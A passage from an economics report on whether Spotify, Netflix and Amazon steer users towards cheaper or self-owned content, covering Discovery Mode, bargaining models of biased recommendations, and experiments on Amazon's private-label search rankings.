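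The quoted terms don't include a rate, but news reports have usually put the commission at 30 per cent of the recording royalty. At that rate, a song with 100,000 monthly streams in the affected contexts needs about 143,000 to earn as much there as before, an increase of 43 per cent. For a commission of *c*, streams must grow by *c*/(1 − *c*) to break even. The break-even point may be lower, because some listeners will save the song and later play it from their own libraries, where no commission applies. If rights holders enrol all competing songs, however, few songs can gain that many streams, while the commission applies to all of them.

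Harper's reports that Spotify does not mark enrolled tracks or PFC in the app. Listeners therefore cannot tell whether a song came up because it suited them or because its label had accepted a lower royalty.

### A discount that is hard to refuse

Gambato and Sandrini add Discovery Mode to the music-service model from the previous section. A label that enrols keeps only a fraction ρ of its royalty on the extra background listening that the service sends it. When the service steers towards supplier *a*, it saves πb − ρπa on each unit instead of πb − πa, so a deeper discount encourages more steering. In the earlier example with royalties of 0.6 and 0.7, the service had no reason to steer, but it would if the cheaper supplier offered a discount of just over a third. Discovery Mode can even create bias between labels with identical royalties.

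In this model, enrolling cannot hurt a label if the platform was not steering before, because the discount applies only to listening the label would not otherwise have had. Spotify applies its discount to all of an enrolled song's streams in the relevant contexts, so a label that enrols and receives little extra promotion can lose money.

If the platform already favours the cheaper label, that label might prefer not to enrol, because it would give up royalties on listening it was getting anyway. Its rival wants to enrol because a discount might reverse the bias. The following example uses the linear version of the model, where users lose γ = 0.15 in value per unit of bias, the effort of choosing tracks is k = 0.2, supplier *a*'s share of the ideal mix is λ = 0.4, πa = 0.5 and πb = 0.7. Monetary amounts are per user.

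| | No Discovery Mode | 80% discount, only *b* enrols | 80% discount, both enrol | 30% discount, both enrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*'s share of all listening | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| *a*'s royalties | 0.307 | 0.060 | 0.233 | 0.308 |
| *b*'s royalties | 0.271 | 0.459 | 0.191 | 0.204 |
| Platform's gain from steering | 0.007 | 0.050 | 0.129 | 0.048 |

With an 80 per cent discount on offer, supplier *a* would be best off if nobody enrolled. But *b* could then enrol alone and raise its royalties from 0.271 to 0.459, leaving *a* with 0.060. Supplier *a* therefore enrols too and earns 0.233. It gets more listening but earns less than it did before Discovery Mode existed. Supplier *b* also earns less, and nearly all the benefit goes to the platform.

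At 30 per cent the threat disappears. Supplier *b*'s discounted music would cost 0.49 against 0.50 for *a*'s, too small a saving to make the platform change direction. Supplier *a* enrols anyway, for a gain of about 0.001. More generally, a platform offering a 30 per cent discount can make this threat only if the cheaper label's royalty is more than 85 per cent of its rival's. (The paper's own threshold is looser. It requires steering towards the more expensive label to be profitable, but not more profitable than the steering the platform already does.)

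So the trap can arise in theory, but at the commission usually reported, it does so only if the labels charge similar royalties and the platform was already steering listeners towards the cheaper one. Gambato and Sandrini do not recommend banning such programmes, because promotion can help independent artists reach listeners who would never have found them otherwise.

### A stalled lawsuit and an investigation in Texas

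In November 2025 Spotify subscriber Genevieve Capolongo sued the company in federal court in Manhattan. Her complaint, *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025), calls Discovery Mode a modern form of payola, the practice of secretly taking payment to promote songs. She had long preferred music outside the mainstream and alleged that Spotify's "personalized" playlists kept serving her Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber. Spotify called the suit "nonsense", as Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify calls ‘payola’ lawsuit ‘nonsense’* reported.

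Recommenders tend to over-recommend popular music even without royalty discounts, so hearing too much Drake does not prove that a discount was responsible. To determine whether one was, the court would have needed Spotify's records of which songs were enrolled and how much enrollment raised their scores.

On 30 April 2026 Judge John G. Koeltl sent Capolongo's case to arbitration because she had accepted Spotify's terms when she opened an account in 2021 and had kept using the service after two notices of updated terms. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit*, the judge also dismissed the class claims with prejudice, so Capolongo cannot bring them again, and paused the court case until the arbitration ends. She was asking for roughly $5 to $21, which few people would pursue alone. The IP Press' *Capolongo v. Spotify and Platform-Controlled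 Dispute Design* points out that Spotify won no ruling that Discovery Mode is lawful. That question still appears to be open in late 2026.

Other subscribers may bring individual claims. In June 2026 the law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow told users on its sign-up page, *Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations?* (2026), that they might be entitled to $500 or more. The firm has since stopped accepting new clients for the matter. Spotify's terms provide for arbitrating large numbers of similar claims in stages.

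State officials do not face the same obstacle. On 22 April 2026, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced an investigation of Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, and demanded information from all five. Investigators want to know whether undisclosed deals with labels, promoters or others affect playlist placement or recommendation rankings, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas AG accuses music platforms of accepting bribes to promote artists*. That seems broad enough to include deals with PFC suppliers. The law firm Benesch advises that authorities may not have to prove that a company intended to deceive consumers or that consumers relied on what it told them. The investigation appears to be ongoing, with no published findings.

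### What a playlist placement is worth

Spotify's choice of tracks matters commercially because playlists change what people hear. In *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2021) measured this effect by tracking songs before and after Spotify added them to or removed them from major playlists, the most followed of which was "Today's Top Hits", with 18.5 million followers at the time. A song's streams jumped when Spotify added it and dropped when Spotify removed it, which is good evidence that the playlist caused the change.

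VoxEU's *Platforms promotion and product discovery* reports that the playlist added about 260,000 streams a day and that songs stayed on it for 74.4 days on average, which makes roughly 19.4 million extra streams. It calculates that rightsholders would receive about $77,000 for those streams at $4 per thousand, or $116,000 to $163,000 at $6 to $8.40 per thousand.

Spotify controls most of this promotion. In November 2020 it ran 866 of the 1,000 most-followed playlists on its service, and these had 90 per cent of the followers. But in a sample of 2018 listening sessions that Schnidman analyses, editorial playlists accounted for only 19 per cent of plays, and algorithmic playlists and radio together for about 14 per cent. If Spotify can steer a third of all listening, it would have to switch about 15 per cent of that third to cheaper music to shift 5 per cent of the total.

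### Tests for playlist bias

A song may rank high on a playlist because curators expect people to like it, so a high rank alone doesn't show favoritism. *Playlisting Favorites* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel, 2021) therefore compares how many streams songs attract after they are ranked. If two groups of songs receive the same rank and one then attracts fewer streams, curators ranked that group higher than its popularity justified.

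They applied the test to "New Music Friday", a weekly list of new releases that Spotify's staff rank by hand in each country. The data cover 14,747 top-20 entries in 26 countries during 2017. Songs on independent labels had fewer streams than major-label songs with the same rank, a difference of 0.962 in the logarithm of streams. Dropping one place on the list was associated with a difference of 0.488, so independent songs received a boost of about two places (0.962 ÷ 0.488). Curators behaved as if a stream of an independent song were worth 40 per cent more than a stream of a major-label song.

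This is surprising if one expects Spotify to favour its part-owners. The major labels together held about 18 per cent of the company in 2008 and about 6 per cent in 2018. The result would make sense if independent music cost Spotify less, but Aguiar and colleagues acknowledge that their 40 per cent figure combines any cost advantage with any other value curators place on independent music. They have no royalty data to separate the two. Their measure of success is also coarse, because it counts streams only on days when a song is in a country's top 200. A song with a modest but steady audience therefore looks like a failure.

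Spotify may also have wanted to depend less on its biggest suppliers. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen (2024), in *Platform Power Struggle*, find that the independent labels' share of new-music promotion rose from 38 per cent in late 2017 to 55 per cent in early 2020, which helps explain why the majors' share of royalties fell. Promoting independents could strengthen Spotify's hand in negotiations even if their music cost the same per stream. Gambato and Sandrini's trap requires bias to have existed before Discovery Mode, and they cite this study as evidence that it did. The study is reasonable evidence that Spotify favoured independents, but not that it favoured the cheapest music.

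### What recommendations are worth to listeners

Schnidman asks more broadly how much listeners would lose without personalised recommendations. The May 2026 version of the study combines listening sessions from the summer of 2018 with Spotify's daily charts. In the model, listeners play a song, skip it or log off, and rightsholders release a song only if they expect its revenue to cover its cost. The estimated median cost of a song that reaches the top 200 is $1.9 million.

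Schnidman then replaces Spotify's recommender with two alternatives. With random recommendations, 248 of 749 songs would no longer be profitable, and consumer surplus, the value listeners get from the service, would fall by 1.9 per cent. With recommendations in proportion to popularity, only 297 would be profitable. Large hits would do well, but consumer surplus would fall by 5.3 per cent.

As the paper describes the calculation, these percentages compare the value of all 749 songs with the value of those that would still be released. They therefore measure the loss from missing songs, but not the annoyance of hearing unsuitable ones. The model also has no price for converting listeners' satisfaction into money, so a 1.9 per cent loss does not mean that people would pay 1.9 per cent less for Spotify.

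Schnidman approximates the recommender by estimating which songs people play to the end, and the song and listener characteristics in the model explain less than 1 per cent of the variation. More importantly for the question of margins, the model treats the recommender as a fixed technology and leaves out Spotify's incentives. The data also predate Discovery Mode. Personalised recommendations could be better than random ones but worse than they would be if every song cost Spotify the same.

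None of these studies isolates a royalty motive. That would require a case in which the royalty changed and the music did not, which Spotify's agreements with PFC suppliers may provide. Some suppliers probably had recordings on the service before they joined the programme. If those recordings suddenly gained playlist placements after the agreement took effect, the rise would be hard to explain by their quality. The comparison requires the date of each agreement and the royalty before and after it, and Spotify has published neither.

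## Netflix and the promotion of its own programmes

Spotify's costs depend at least partly on what people play, but Netflix usually agrees a price for a film or series before anyone watches it. Its annual report for 2025, which Jeon and Drugov quote, describes its content licences as running for a fixed fee and a set period. The deal for the sitcom *Seinfeld*, made in 2019 and due to expire in 2026, reportedly cost $500 million (Fortune, 2024). Netflix pays the same total however much people watch, so each episode played would cost it $5 if viewers played 100 million episodes over the term of the deal, and $2.50 if they played 200 million.

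An additional viewing of one of Netflix's own programmes, which it calls Originals, also adds only the cost of a little streaming capacity, because the company has paid for the production before release. Since there is no royalty gap between Originals and licensed programmes, Netflix saves no money on that viewing by showing someone an Original instead of a licensed programme.

Jeon and Drugov suggest that the platform and its supplier choose a lump sum because both do better than under a royalty, where steering lowers what subscribers will pay. But licences expire, and a platform that expects to negotiate again has other reasons to care about what people watch now.

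### The bargaining motive

In Jeon and Drugov's model, a platform owns programme A and licenses programme B from a single supplier, one year at a time, for two years. Each year the platform and the supplier first negotiate the fee. The platform then sets its subscription price, and users decide whether to pay. The platform recommends A or B to each user only after these decisions.

Users' tastes are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. A user at point *x* gets vA − τx from watching A and vB − τ(1 − x) from watching B, where vA and vB measure the quality of the programmes and τ (tau) measures how much a poor match lowers the user's payoff. The platform knows each user's position but users do not, so they learn about their own tastes from its recommendations. Someone who is recommended A concludes that programmes like A probably suit them, and starts the second year with that belief.

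Neither the platform nor the supplier learns anything new about the programmes. What changes is how much users expect to enjoy each one, and so how much they would pay. If the negotiations fail, the platform can offer only A. The fee therefore depends on how much B adds:

fee = (1 − α)(U_AB − U_A)

Here U_AB is what users would pay on average for both programmes, U_A is what they would pay for A alone, and α is the platform's bargaining power, the fraction of the gain from carrying B that it keeps. The platform can lower next year's fee by convincing more users this year that A suits them.

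Suppose both programmes have a quality of 10 euros, τ is 4 and α is 0.7. Honest recommendations send half the users to each programme. Users who received A expect A to be worth 9 euros to them next year, and users who received B expect A to be worth only 7, so A alone would sell for 8 on average. With both programmes on offer, every user expects a value of 9. The second-year fee is 0.3 × (9 − 8), or 0.30 euros per user.

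Suppose the platform recommends A to 60 per cent of users in the first year, while all users still believe its recommendations are honest. A alone is then worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.2, and the fee falls to 0.3 × (9 − 8.2) = 0.24. The deception costs the platform nothing in the first year, because users have already paid.

Users who understand this temptation will discount what the platform tells them. In the model's equilibrium, where users correctly guess the bias, the platform recommends A to 87.5 per cent of them. It does not recommend A to more users because a recommendation of B is now rare and therefore convincing. Users who are recommended B expect the full service to be worth 9.75 next year, against 8.89 for those who are recommended A. Moving one more user from B to A would raise the value of A alone by 2 and lower the value of the full service by 0.86. These changes have weights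 of 0.3 and 0.7 in the platform's profit, so they cancel out.

The platform gains nothing from this steering, because users expect it and the second-year fee is again 0.30. In the first year, 37.5 per cent of users watched the wrong programme, and users paid 8.44 instead of 9 because they expected poor recommendations. The platform loses 0.39 per user and the supplier loses 0.17. Both would gain if the platform could commit to honest recommendations, but users cannot observe the bias, so they would not believe a promise.

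### When the better programme belongs to someone else

The platform also wants users to think highly of the whole service, since that raises the price they will pay next year. Users expect more when they are told that the better of two programmes suits them. This gives the platform a reason to over-recommend whichever programme looks better in advance, even if the supplier owns it. Jeon and Drugov offer this as one possible explanation for recommenders' tendency to recommend titles that are already popular.

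The table applies their formulas to the same example, with different qualities and bargaining power. Each figure is the share of users to whom the platform recommends its own programme in the first year.

| | Honest | α = 0.7 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's programme better by 0.8 | 40% | 56% | 35% | 28% |
| Equal quality | 50% | 88% | 56% | 50% |
| Platform's programme better by 0.8 | 60% | 100% | 81% | 72% |

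When α is 1, the platform pays no fee, so it gains nothing from weakening the supplier and exaggerates the appeal of the better programme. As α falls, the bargaining motive becomes dominant. In the top row the two motives conflict, and a platform with α = 0.9 favours the supplier. If α fell below 0.625 in that row, users would stop believing recommendations of A and would all watch B.

I trust the direction of the model's results more than their size. In the model, the platform can charge each user a different price in the second year, depending on what it recommended in the first, and Netflix does not price its service that way. Users in the model also learn from recommendations but not from watching. Real viewers learn more about a programme by watching it than from the recommendation, which should weaken both motives.

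The model also suggests that cheap generated content would affect a video service differently from a music service. If AI halved the cost of making a series, Netflix would have no new reason to steer people towards it, since an extra viewing already costs Netflix nothing. Quality would matter more than production cost. If AI tools raised the quality of the platform's programme from 0.8 below the supplier's to the same level, its share under honest recommendations would rise from 40 to 50 per cent. With α at 0.7, its actual share would rise from 56 to 88 per cent. Generated programmes would strengthen the bargaining motive once they were good enough to replace licensed ones.

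### How much viewing recommendations cause

Either motive matters only if recommendations change what people watch. Jeon and Drugov cite a 2015 estimate that more than 80 per cent of streaming on Netflix follows a recommendation, but people would have found many of those programmes anyway. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) uses Netflix's own data to separate the viewing that recommendations cause from the viewing that would have happened without them. Five of the six researchers were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and Aridor, whose model of platform originals appeared earlier in this report, was a paid contractor.

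The study covers about 2 million American users over 35 days in early 2025, with a catalogue of roughly 7,000 titles. In its model, a user watches one title or nothing each day. The chance of choosing a title depends on how well it fits the user's viewing history, and is higher if the title appears in the large billboard at the top of the home page or among the first 25 or first 100 recommendations.

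Estimating that bonus is hard because Netflix recommends thrillers to people who like thrillers. The recommender shows some titles partly at random to learn about them, so similar users see different pages, and the researchers use this variation. They checked the model against a separate five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix showed one category of programme more often at the expense of others. The model's predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

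According to the model, random recommendations would reduce engagement, here the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, by 16 per cent. Showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce it by 12 per cent, and using a basic version of matrix factorisation, the method described in the first section, by 4 per cent. These last two methods would also concentrate viewing on far fewer titles. The losses could be larger in practice, because the model assumes that users would trust a worse recommender as much as they trust the current one.

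People are much more likely to watch a title when Netflix recommends it to them than an average user is without a recommendation. The study attributes 51.3 per cent of this difference to selection, meaning that Netflix picks people who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Exposure, the effect of showing the title to an average user, accounts for 6.8 per cent. The other 41.9 per cent is targeting, the extra response from the people Netflix picks.

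Suppose an average user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of watching a title on a day when they don't see it recommended. The study finds that seeing the recommendation roughly triples this chance, to 3 in 1,000. The percentages then imply that the people Netflix chooses to show the recommendation to would have a chance of about 16 in 1,000 without it and 30 in 1,000 with it. So among people who see a typical title recommended, the recommendation causes a little under half of their viewing of that title, although some of this extra viewing replaces viewing of other titles.

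The division between exposure and targeting depends on how the model is specified. In the model, each title's bonus is the same for every user, so users respond differently only because their tastes and alternatives differ. The researchers did not directly measure whether some users are more easily persuaded than others.

Netflix evidently can't make people watch just anything. If it gave the billboard to an original that suited few of its users, it would mostly waste the space. It has more freedom with someone who would enjoy either of two dramas, one of them its own, because recommending a drama nearly doubles the chance that this person will watch it. Choosing its own would probably reduce engagement slightly, since even a page of random titles would reduce it by only 16 per cent.

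Titles of middling popularity benefit most from targeting. Hits find an audience without it, and the most obscure titles may appeal to so few people that Netflix cannot identify those viewers. The supplier of a moderately popular licensed drama is therefore probably more vulnerable to steering than the owner of *Seinfeld*.

The same model can estimate how much total viewing would fall if Netflix removed a title and users turned to something else. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* explains that this is otherwise hard to judge because subscribers pay a flat fee for everything and no title has its own price. The estimate is close to U_AB − U_A in the bargaining model, but measured in viewing instead of money. Netflix keeps these figures confidential, so a supplier presumably has to negotiate without them.

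### Whether Netflix favours its originals

No published study seems to have isolated a bias towards originals on Netflix. Zielnicki and colleagues had suitable data, but they don't report separate results for original and licensed titles.

Originals make up a larger share of the most-watched titles than of viewing as a whole. Fortune reported that 62 of the 100 most-watched titles on Netflix in the first half of 2023 were originals, and that only four of the top 25 were licensed. The European Audiovisual Observatory has measured combined viewing on Netflix, Amazon Prime Video, Disney+ and HBO Max in nine EU countries. According to informitv's *Fiction dominates online video viewing* (2025), originals made up 54 per cent of the top 100 titles in that data. Cineuropa reports from the Observatory's figures that originals accounted for only 36 per cent of series viewing and 25 per cent of film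 viewing, and that both shares had declined as the services slowed their investment in originals. Since films made up 22 per cent of viewing time, originals accounted for about a third of total viewing time.

More recent figures do not show how viewing on Netflix divides between original and licensed titles. Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026) announces a record 97 billion hours of viewing but gives no such breakdown. Parrot Analytics' *Netflix is growing engagement but what generates economic value* estimates that library titles, as opposed to new releases, rose from about 51 per cent of viewing in early 2023 to about 63 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, but that category includes both programmes Netflix owns and ones it licenses. If older programmes account for more of the viewing, licence renewals matter more, and so does having an owned library to fall back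 on.

High viewing of originals would not prove bias, because originals are often new and expensive to make, and people who want to see them usually have to subscribe. Netflix says on its help page that its recommendations estimate how likely a user is to enjoy a title, based on factors such as the user's viewing and that of people with similar tastes. Netflix calls this a high-level description, and it doesn't rule out other influences on what users see.

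Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2025* (2025) calls watch time the company's best indicator of "member happiness". Like Spotify's skip rates, watch time would miss much of the harm from steering, for instance when someone watches a Netflix original for as long as they would have watched a licensed film they would have liked more.

For *Close Contact for Context*, Iordache, García Leiva and Raats (2025) opened new accounts on Netflix, Prime Video, Disney+ and Apple TV+ in Spain and Belgium and watched nothing on them, so that past viewing could not affect the home page. They followed newly added European titles in October 2023, and again in Spain in November 2024. On all four services, only originals and exclusives appeared in the large banner at the top of the page. Some independent licensed titles never appeared on the pages they checked.

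This is good evidence of whose programmes get the best position when a service knows little about the viewer, but weaker evidence of bias, because the banners mostly advertised new seasons of series that were already popular, and many new users may have wanted those. The sample was also small, and the researchers did not try to measure which titles would have suited people best.

*Dissecting Netflix's Self-Preferencing* (Leung, Qi and Strumpf, 2025) comes closer to testing whether Netflix favours its own programmes. It combines Netflix's American catalogue from 2016 to 2025 with its Top 10 lists, streaming records from tens of millions of smart TVs, and visits to Wikipedia pages as a measure of popularity outside Netflix. Originals were substantially more likely to enter the Top 10 than licensed titles of similar popularity, and being an original mattered about as much as popularity. The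 gap was largest for series. Entering the Top 10 then increased a title's viewing. In a revised version, Leung, Qi and Strumpf (2026) find that this increase was smaller on devices with a long history of Netflix viewing, perhaps because personal recommendations had replaced general lists for these viewers.

Leung and colleagues interpret the results as self-preferencing, but Netflix presents the Top 10 as a record of what people watch. An original could reach the Top 10 because Netflix promoted it heavily, or because people who read about it on Wikipedia and want to see it have to watch it on Netflix, whereas they may have already seen a licensed film elsewhere. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

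Their finding about cancellations bears more directly on the bargaining motive. When a licensed series left Netflix, subscribers became significantly more likely to cancel, while the departure of a film made little difference. Suppliers of series should therefore have more leverage at renewal than suppliers of films, and Netflix should gain more from attaching viewers to its own series. The larger Top 10 gap for series fits this account, though it would also appear if Netflix's series were more popular with its subscribers than Wikipedia visits suggest.

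## Amazon's own brands in its search results

Netflix's originals may rank high because Netflix promotes them or because subscribers want them, and outside researchers have struggled to tell which. The same uncertainty applies to Amazon, which sells batteries, socks and paper towels under its own brands, such as Amazon Basics and Solimo, alongside other companies' products. These private labels, as retailers call them, are a shop's equivalent of first-party content. Amazon is easier to study than a streaming service because anyone can run a search and record the order of the results, and three economists have found a way to change what individual shoppers see.

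### Why a high rank doesn't prove bias

The simplest test compares Amazon's products with similar ones from other companies:

rank = effect of visible characteristics + α × own brand + effect of everything else

"Own brand" is 1 for an Amazon product and 0 for any other, and the visible characteristics include price, star rating and number of reviews. The top result has rank 1, so if α is −10, Amazon's products appear ten places higher than other products with the same visible characteristics.

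That could be self-preferencing, or buyers could like Amazon's products for reasons missing from the data. Amazon presumably knows which batteries customers return and which they reorder. A ranking that used this information fairly might still put Amazon Basics near the top, and a researcher without it would mistake the difference for bias.

Brands that Amazon doesn't own can have large rank advantages too. Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, estimated α separately for 142 other brands that appear often in Amazon's results. Kleenex, Sony and Duracell ranked much higher than their visible characteristics predicted. Amazon's advantage was among the largest. That is suspicious, but an unusually popular brand could also have an advantage that large.

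The test can also miss bias. Researchers usually treat a large number of reviews as a sign of quality, but a product that Amazon shows first will sell more and collect more reviews. Adjusting for reviews then counts some of the effect of past favouritism as merit. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, found that Amazon's brands gain reviews faster than comparable products from the first review, and noted that Amazon can ask for reviews of its own brands more often.

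*Amazon Ranks Its Own Products First, FTC Lawsuit Says* (The Markup, 2023) reports that, in the publication's 2021 investigation, knowing only whether a product belonged to an Amazon brand was enough to predict 70 per cent of the time whether it took the top position. Star ratings and review counts were less predictive. Amazon denied favouring its brands and said that the top positions labelled "featured from our brands" were "merchandising placements", not search results or advertising.

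Researchers could check whether songs deserved their rank on Spotify's playlists by counting the streams the songs later attracted. Amazon does not publish sales for each product, so researchers can rarely run a similar check there.

### Prominence that other sellers pay for

For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) recruited a panel of shoppers who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, the products Amazon showed them and each product's position. Amazon's brands ranked higher than products with similar observable characteristics.

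They found that Amazon's brands received 30 to 60 per cent as much extra prominence as sponsored products, whose sellers pay Amazon for a better position. If an advertisement moved a product up ten places, for example, being an Amazon brand would move it up three to six.

The comparison gives a rough commercial value for the advantage, since other sellers would have to buy it. It doesn't solve the identification problem, because "observably similar" products may still differ in ways that matter to buyers.

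### Hiding Amazon's brands from shoppers

For their 2025 study, the same economists used an extension that could alter Amazon's pages as well as record them. They recruited American adults through Facebook advertisements between June and early October 2023. Participants had to shop on a computer, use Chrome and buy from Amazon at least two or three times a month. Of the 2,063 people who installed the extension, 1,549 completed the shopping tasks and 903 stayed until the study ended eight weeks later.

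The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. It left the first group's pages unchanged. For the second group, it hid Amazon's brands and moved other products up to fill the gaps. For the third, it hid an equal number of randomly chosen products, to show how much of any effect comes from having fewer products to choose from.

Participants added products from six categories to a wish list. For one participant in three, the researchers bought an item from the list and gave the rest of $50 as a gift card, so participants had a reason to choose carefully and not overspend.

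Hiding Amazon's brands cut their share of the products shoppers chose from 9 to 2 per cent; shoppers could still reach a few through pages such as their past orders. The replacements had about the same average price, star rating and eligibility for Prime, Amazon's paid delivery membership. The main difference was in the number of reviews, which averaged about 19,000 per chosen product instead of 28,000. For the reasons above, the lower number might mean that the replacements were worse, or only that Amazon had promoted them less.

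Shoppers put in about as much effort without Amazon's brands as with them, running about two searches and opening about two product pages for each product. Over the following eight weeks, Amazon's share of their visits to retail websites stayed at about 53 per cent. Among the 158 people who received an item and later rated it, satisfaction was no lower without Amazon's brands, though a sample this small could miss a modest difference.

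### What shoppers would lose

These results suggest that Amazon's brands are easy to replace. But the same person may value two similar-looking products differently, so Farronato and colleagues also used the choices to estimate consumer surplus. Their model includes price, reviews, delivery speed, brand and position on the page, and allows the value of Amazon's brands to vary from person to person.

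The experiment helped them separate the effect of a product's position from that of its quality. When the extension hides the third result, the fourth moves up to third, but the product stays the same. By comparing where Amazon originally placed each product with where the shopper saw it, they estimated that position accounts for about half of the link between rank and choice, and unseen quality for the rest. They also estimated that dropping from fifth place to ninth hurts a product about as much as a $1 price rise.

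They then simulated several changes to the search results, using 19 product categories in which Amazon has brands.

| Change to the search results | Consumer surplus per search | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.22 | |
| Remove Amazon's brands | $3.04 | −5.5% |
| Remove Amazon's brands, but keep other prices fixed | $3.06 | −4.9% |
| Remove the same number of products at random | $3.11 | −3.2% |
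| Move Amazon's brands down four places | $3.21 | −0.3% |

Removing Amazon's brands would cost shoppers about 18 cents per search. About a tenth of the loss comes from other sellers raising their prices, and the rest from shoppers having fewer products they like. The loss exceeds 5 per cent in 13 of the 19 categories and 10 per cent in some. It is largest for acid reducers, batteries, monitor cables and bin bags, and smallest for laundry detergent, umbrellas and moisturisers. Moisturisers are the only category in which shoppers would lose more if random products were removed than if Amazon's were, possibly because Amazon's moisturisers push ones that shoppers like better down the page.

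The 5.5 per cent figure probably overstates how distinctive Amazon's brands are. In a model of this kind, every product is the best match for some shoppers' personal tastes, so removing any product reduces surplus. The random removal measures this effect, which accounts for more than half of the total. The dollar amounts also depend on an assumption about price sensitivity. The researchers had no independent variation in prices, so they set price sensitivity to make the model match sellers' reported profit margins.

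### Why demotion doesn't help shoppers

In the new data, Amazon's brands ranked about four places higher than products with similar information on the search page, which agrees with the 2023 study. The advantage fell to about two places once the researchers also used shoppers' choices to adjust for appeal that the page doesn't show. Roughly half of the apparent favouritism therefore reflects shoppers liking Amazon's products more than the listings would suggest.

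The other half looks more like real favouritism, yet moving Amazon's brands down by two or four places slightly reduced consumer surplus in every category. Farronato and colleagues attribute this to differences in taste. Suppose that 100 shoppers see a page of 50 similar products. Nearly all of them think brand B is decent, but only two like it best. Most are indifferent to Amazon's brand, but five like it best. A ranking based on average appeal would put B above Amazon's brand, which would save two shoppers some scrolling but make five scroll further.

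Tastes also varied widely among survey participants. On average, they would pay $1.75 less for an Amazon brand than for a comparable $25 product, but many valued the two equally and a sizeable group would pay more for Amazon's.

The two studies are compatible because the first measured whether Amazon's brands rank higher than similar products, and the second measured whether shoppers would gain if those brands didn't. A platform can favour its own products without making its average customer worse off, especially when the products are cheap and decent. Sellers whose products rank lower as a result are still worse off, and the estimates don't include their losses.

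The simulation is weaker evidence that Amazon's ranking is the best one for shoppers. It moves every Amazon product down by the same number of places, including the ones that deserve their position. If the favouritism is concentrated in a few poor products, demoting only those might help shoppers. The model also covers only the short run, before other companies decide whether a category is still worth entering. Fradkin became an Amazon employee in August 2025, shortly after the three economists submitted the paper. Boston University and Harvard Business School paid for the research.

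### The change in October 2023

When a platform suddenly changes its behaviour, researchers can study favouritism without knowing where a product should rank. The quality of a battery rarely changes overnight, so if Amazon's batteries drop down the page in a single month and other brands' don't, Amazon has probably changed how it treats its own products.

Waldfogel ran 100 common searches every week on Amazon's sites in 22 countries, from late June 2023 to March 2024, and saved the first three pages of results. This produced more than 8 million listings, 1.5 per cent of them for Amazon's brands. At first, Amazon's brands ranked about 30 places higher than their visible characteristics predicted. In October 2023 the advantage fell to about 20 places and stayed there, while other common brands kept their usual positions.

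The revised version, *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny* (2024), shows how the advantage shrank. Only about a quarter of the change came from Amazon ranking the same products lower. The rest came from changes in which products it listed, as some of Amazon's best-placed items disappeared from the first three pages. The number of Amazon products ranked above about 30th place fell by half. Amazon was also closing some of its house brands around that time, but Waldfogel found that listings dropped even among products Amazon still sold.

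The timing suggests that Amazon was responding to regulators, but it doesn't show which one. On 6 September the European Commission designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts self-preferencing. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the company on 26 September. The advantage of Amazon's brands fell by a similar amount in the EU, the United States and elsewhere, so other countries can't serve as a comparison to isolate the effect of the European law. Waldfogel first attributed the fall to the European designation, but in the revised paper he more cautiously links it to antitrust pressure in general. The later interpretation seems better, although the European law may well have contributed.

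Amazon told the Commission in March 2024 that its rankings were unbiased and weighed objective inputs neutrally. Waldfogel points out that if this was true in March, Amazon had been favouring its own products before the change. But the products' appeal may have justified the earlier ranking, in which case Amazon was now ranking them too low.

Participants in the field experiment did their shopping tasks at or soon after enrolment, mostly before October, so the four-place advantage mainly describes Amazon's ranking before the change. The change came within weeks and was somewhat like the one the economists later simulated. If their model is right, shoppers gained nothing from it and may have lost a little, but Waldfogel did not measure the effect on shoppers.

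### Commitments in Europe and a lawsuit in the United States

Supermarkets also put their own brands in good positions, often right beside the national brands they resemble. Own brands make up almost 20 per cent of products sold in physical shops, compared with 2.5 per cent of Amazon purchases in the order histories of the field experiment's participants. Regulators have nevertheless focused more on Amazon because so many other sellers depend on it.

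In December 2022 the European Commission closed two investigations into Amazon after the company made legally binding commitments. The Commission did not decide whether Amazon had broken the law. Amazon promised not to use independent sellers' non-public data in its own retail business. It also promised to treat all sellers equally when choosing the offer for the Buy Box, the panel on a product page with the purchase button. It would show a second offer there if the price or delivery differed enough from the first. Other commitments covered sellers' access to Prime and their choice of delivery companies. Each commitment lasts five or seven years, and those on the Buy Box and Prime exclude Italy, where the national competition authority had already acted.

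The Buy Box commitments deal with favouritism between sellers of the same product, while the studies above deal with favouritism between products in search rankings, such as whether shoppers see Duracell or Amazon Basics batteries first. When several sellers, which may include Amazon, offer the same Duracell batteries, the Buy Box determines which of them gets the sale. Because the product is the same, differences in taste matter much less, and bias should be easier to identify.

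In announcing the American lawsuit, the FTC accused Amazon of biasing its search results towards its own products over ones it "knows are of better quality". The complaint focuses on recommendation panels that Amazon placed among the search results, including one for "expert" recommendations. According to ABC 17 News' *Amazon algorithm juiced prices, cost US consumers $1 billion*, a less redacted version alleges that Amazon presented products such as its Kindle as recommended by expert reviewers when they hadn't earned the recommendation. The complaint quotes an Amazon executive as saying that many on the team felt "it was not an Amazonian thing to do".

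If accurate, this is better evidence of intent than any ranking study could be. But these are allegations, some from press reports, and they concern panels with a false badge more than the order of ordinary search results.

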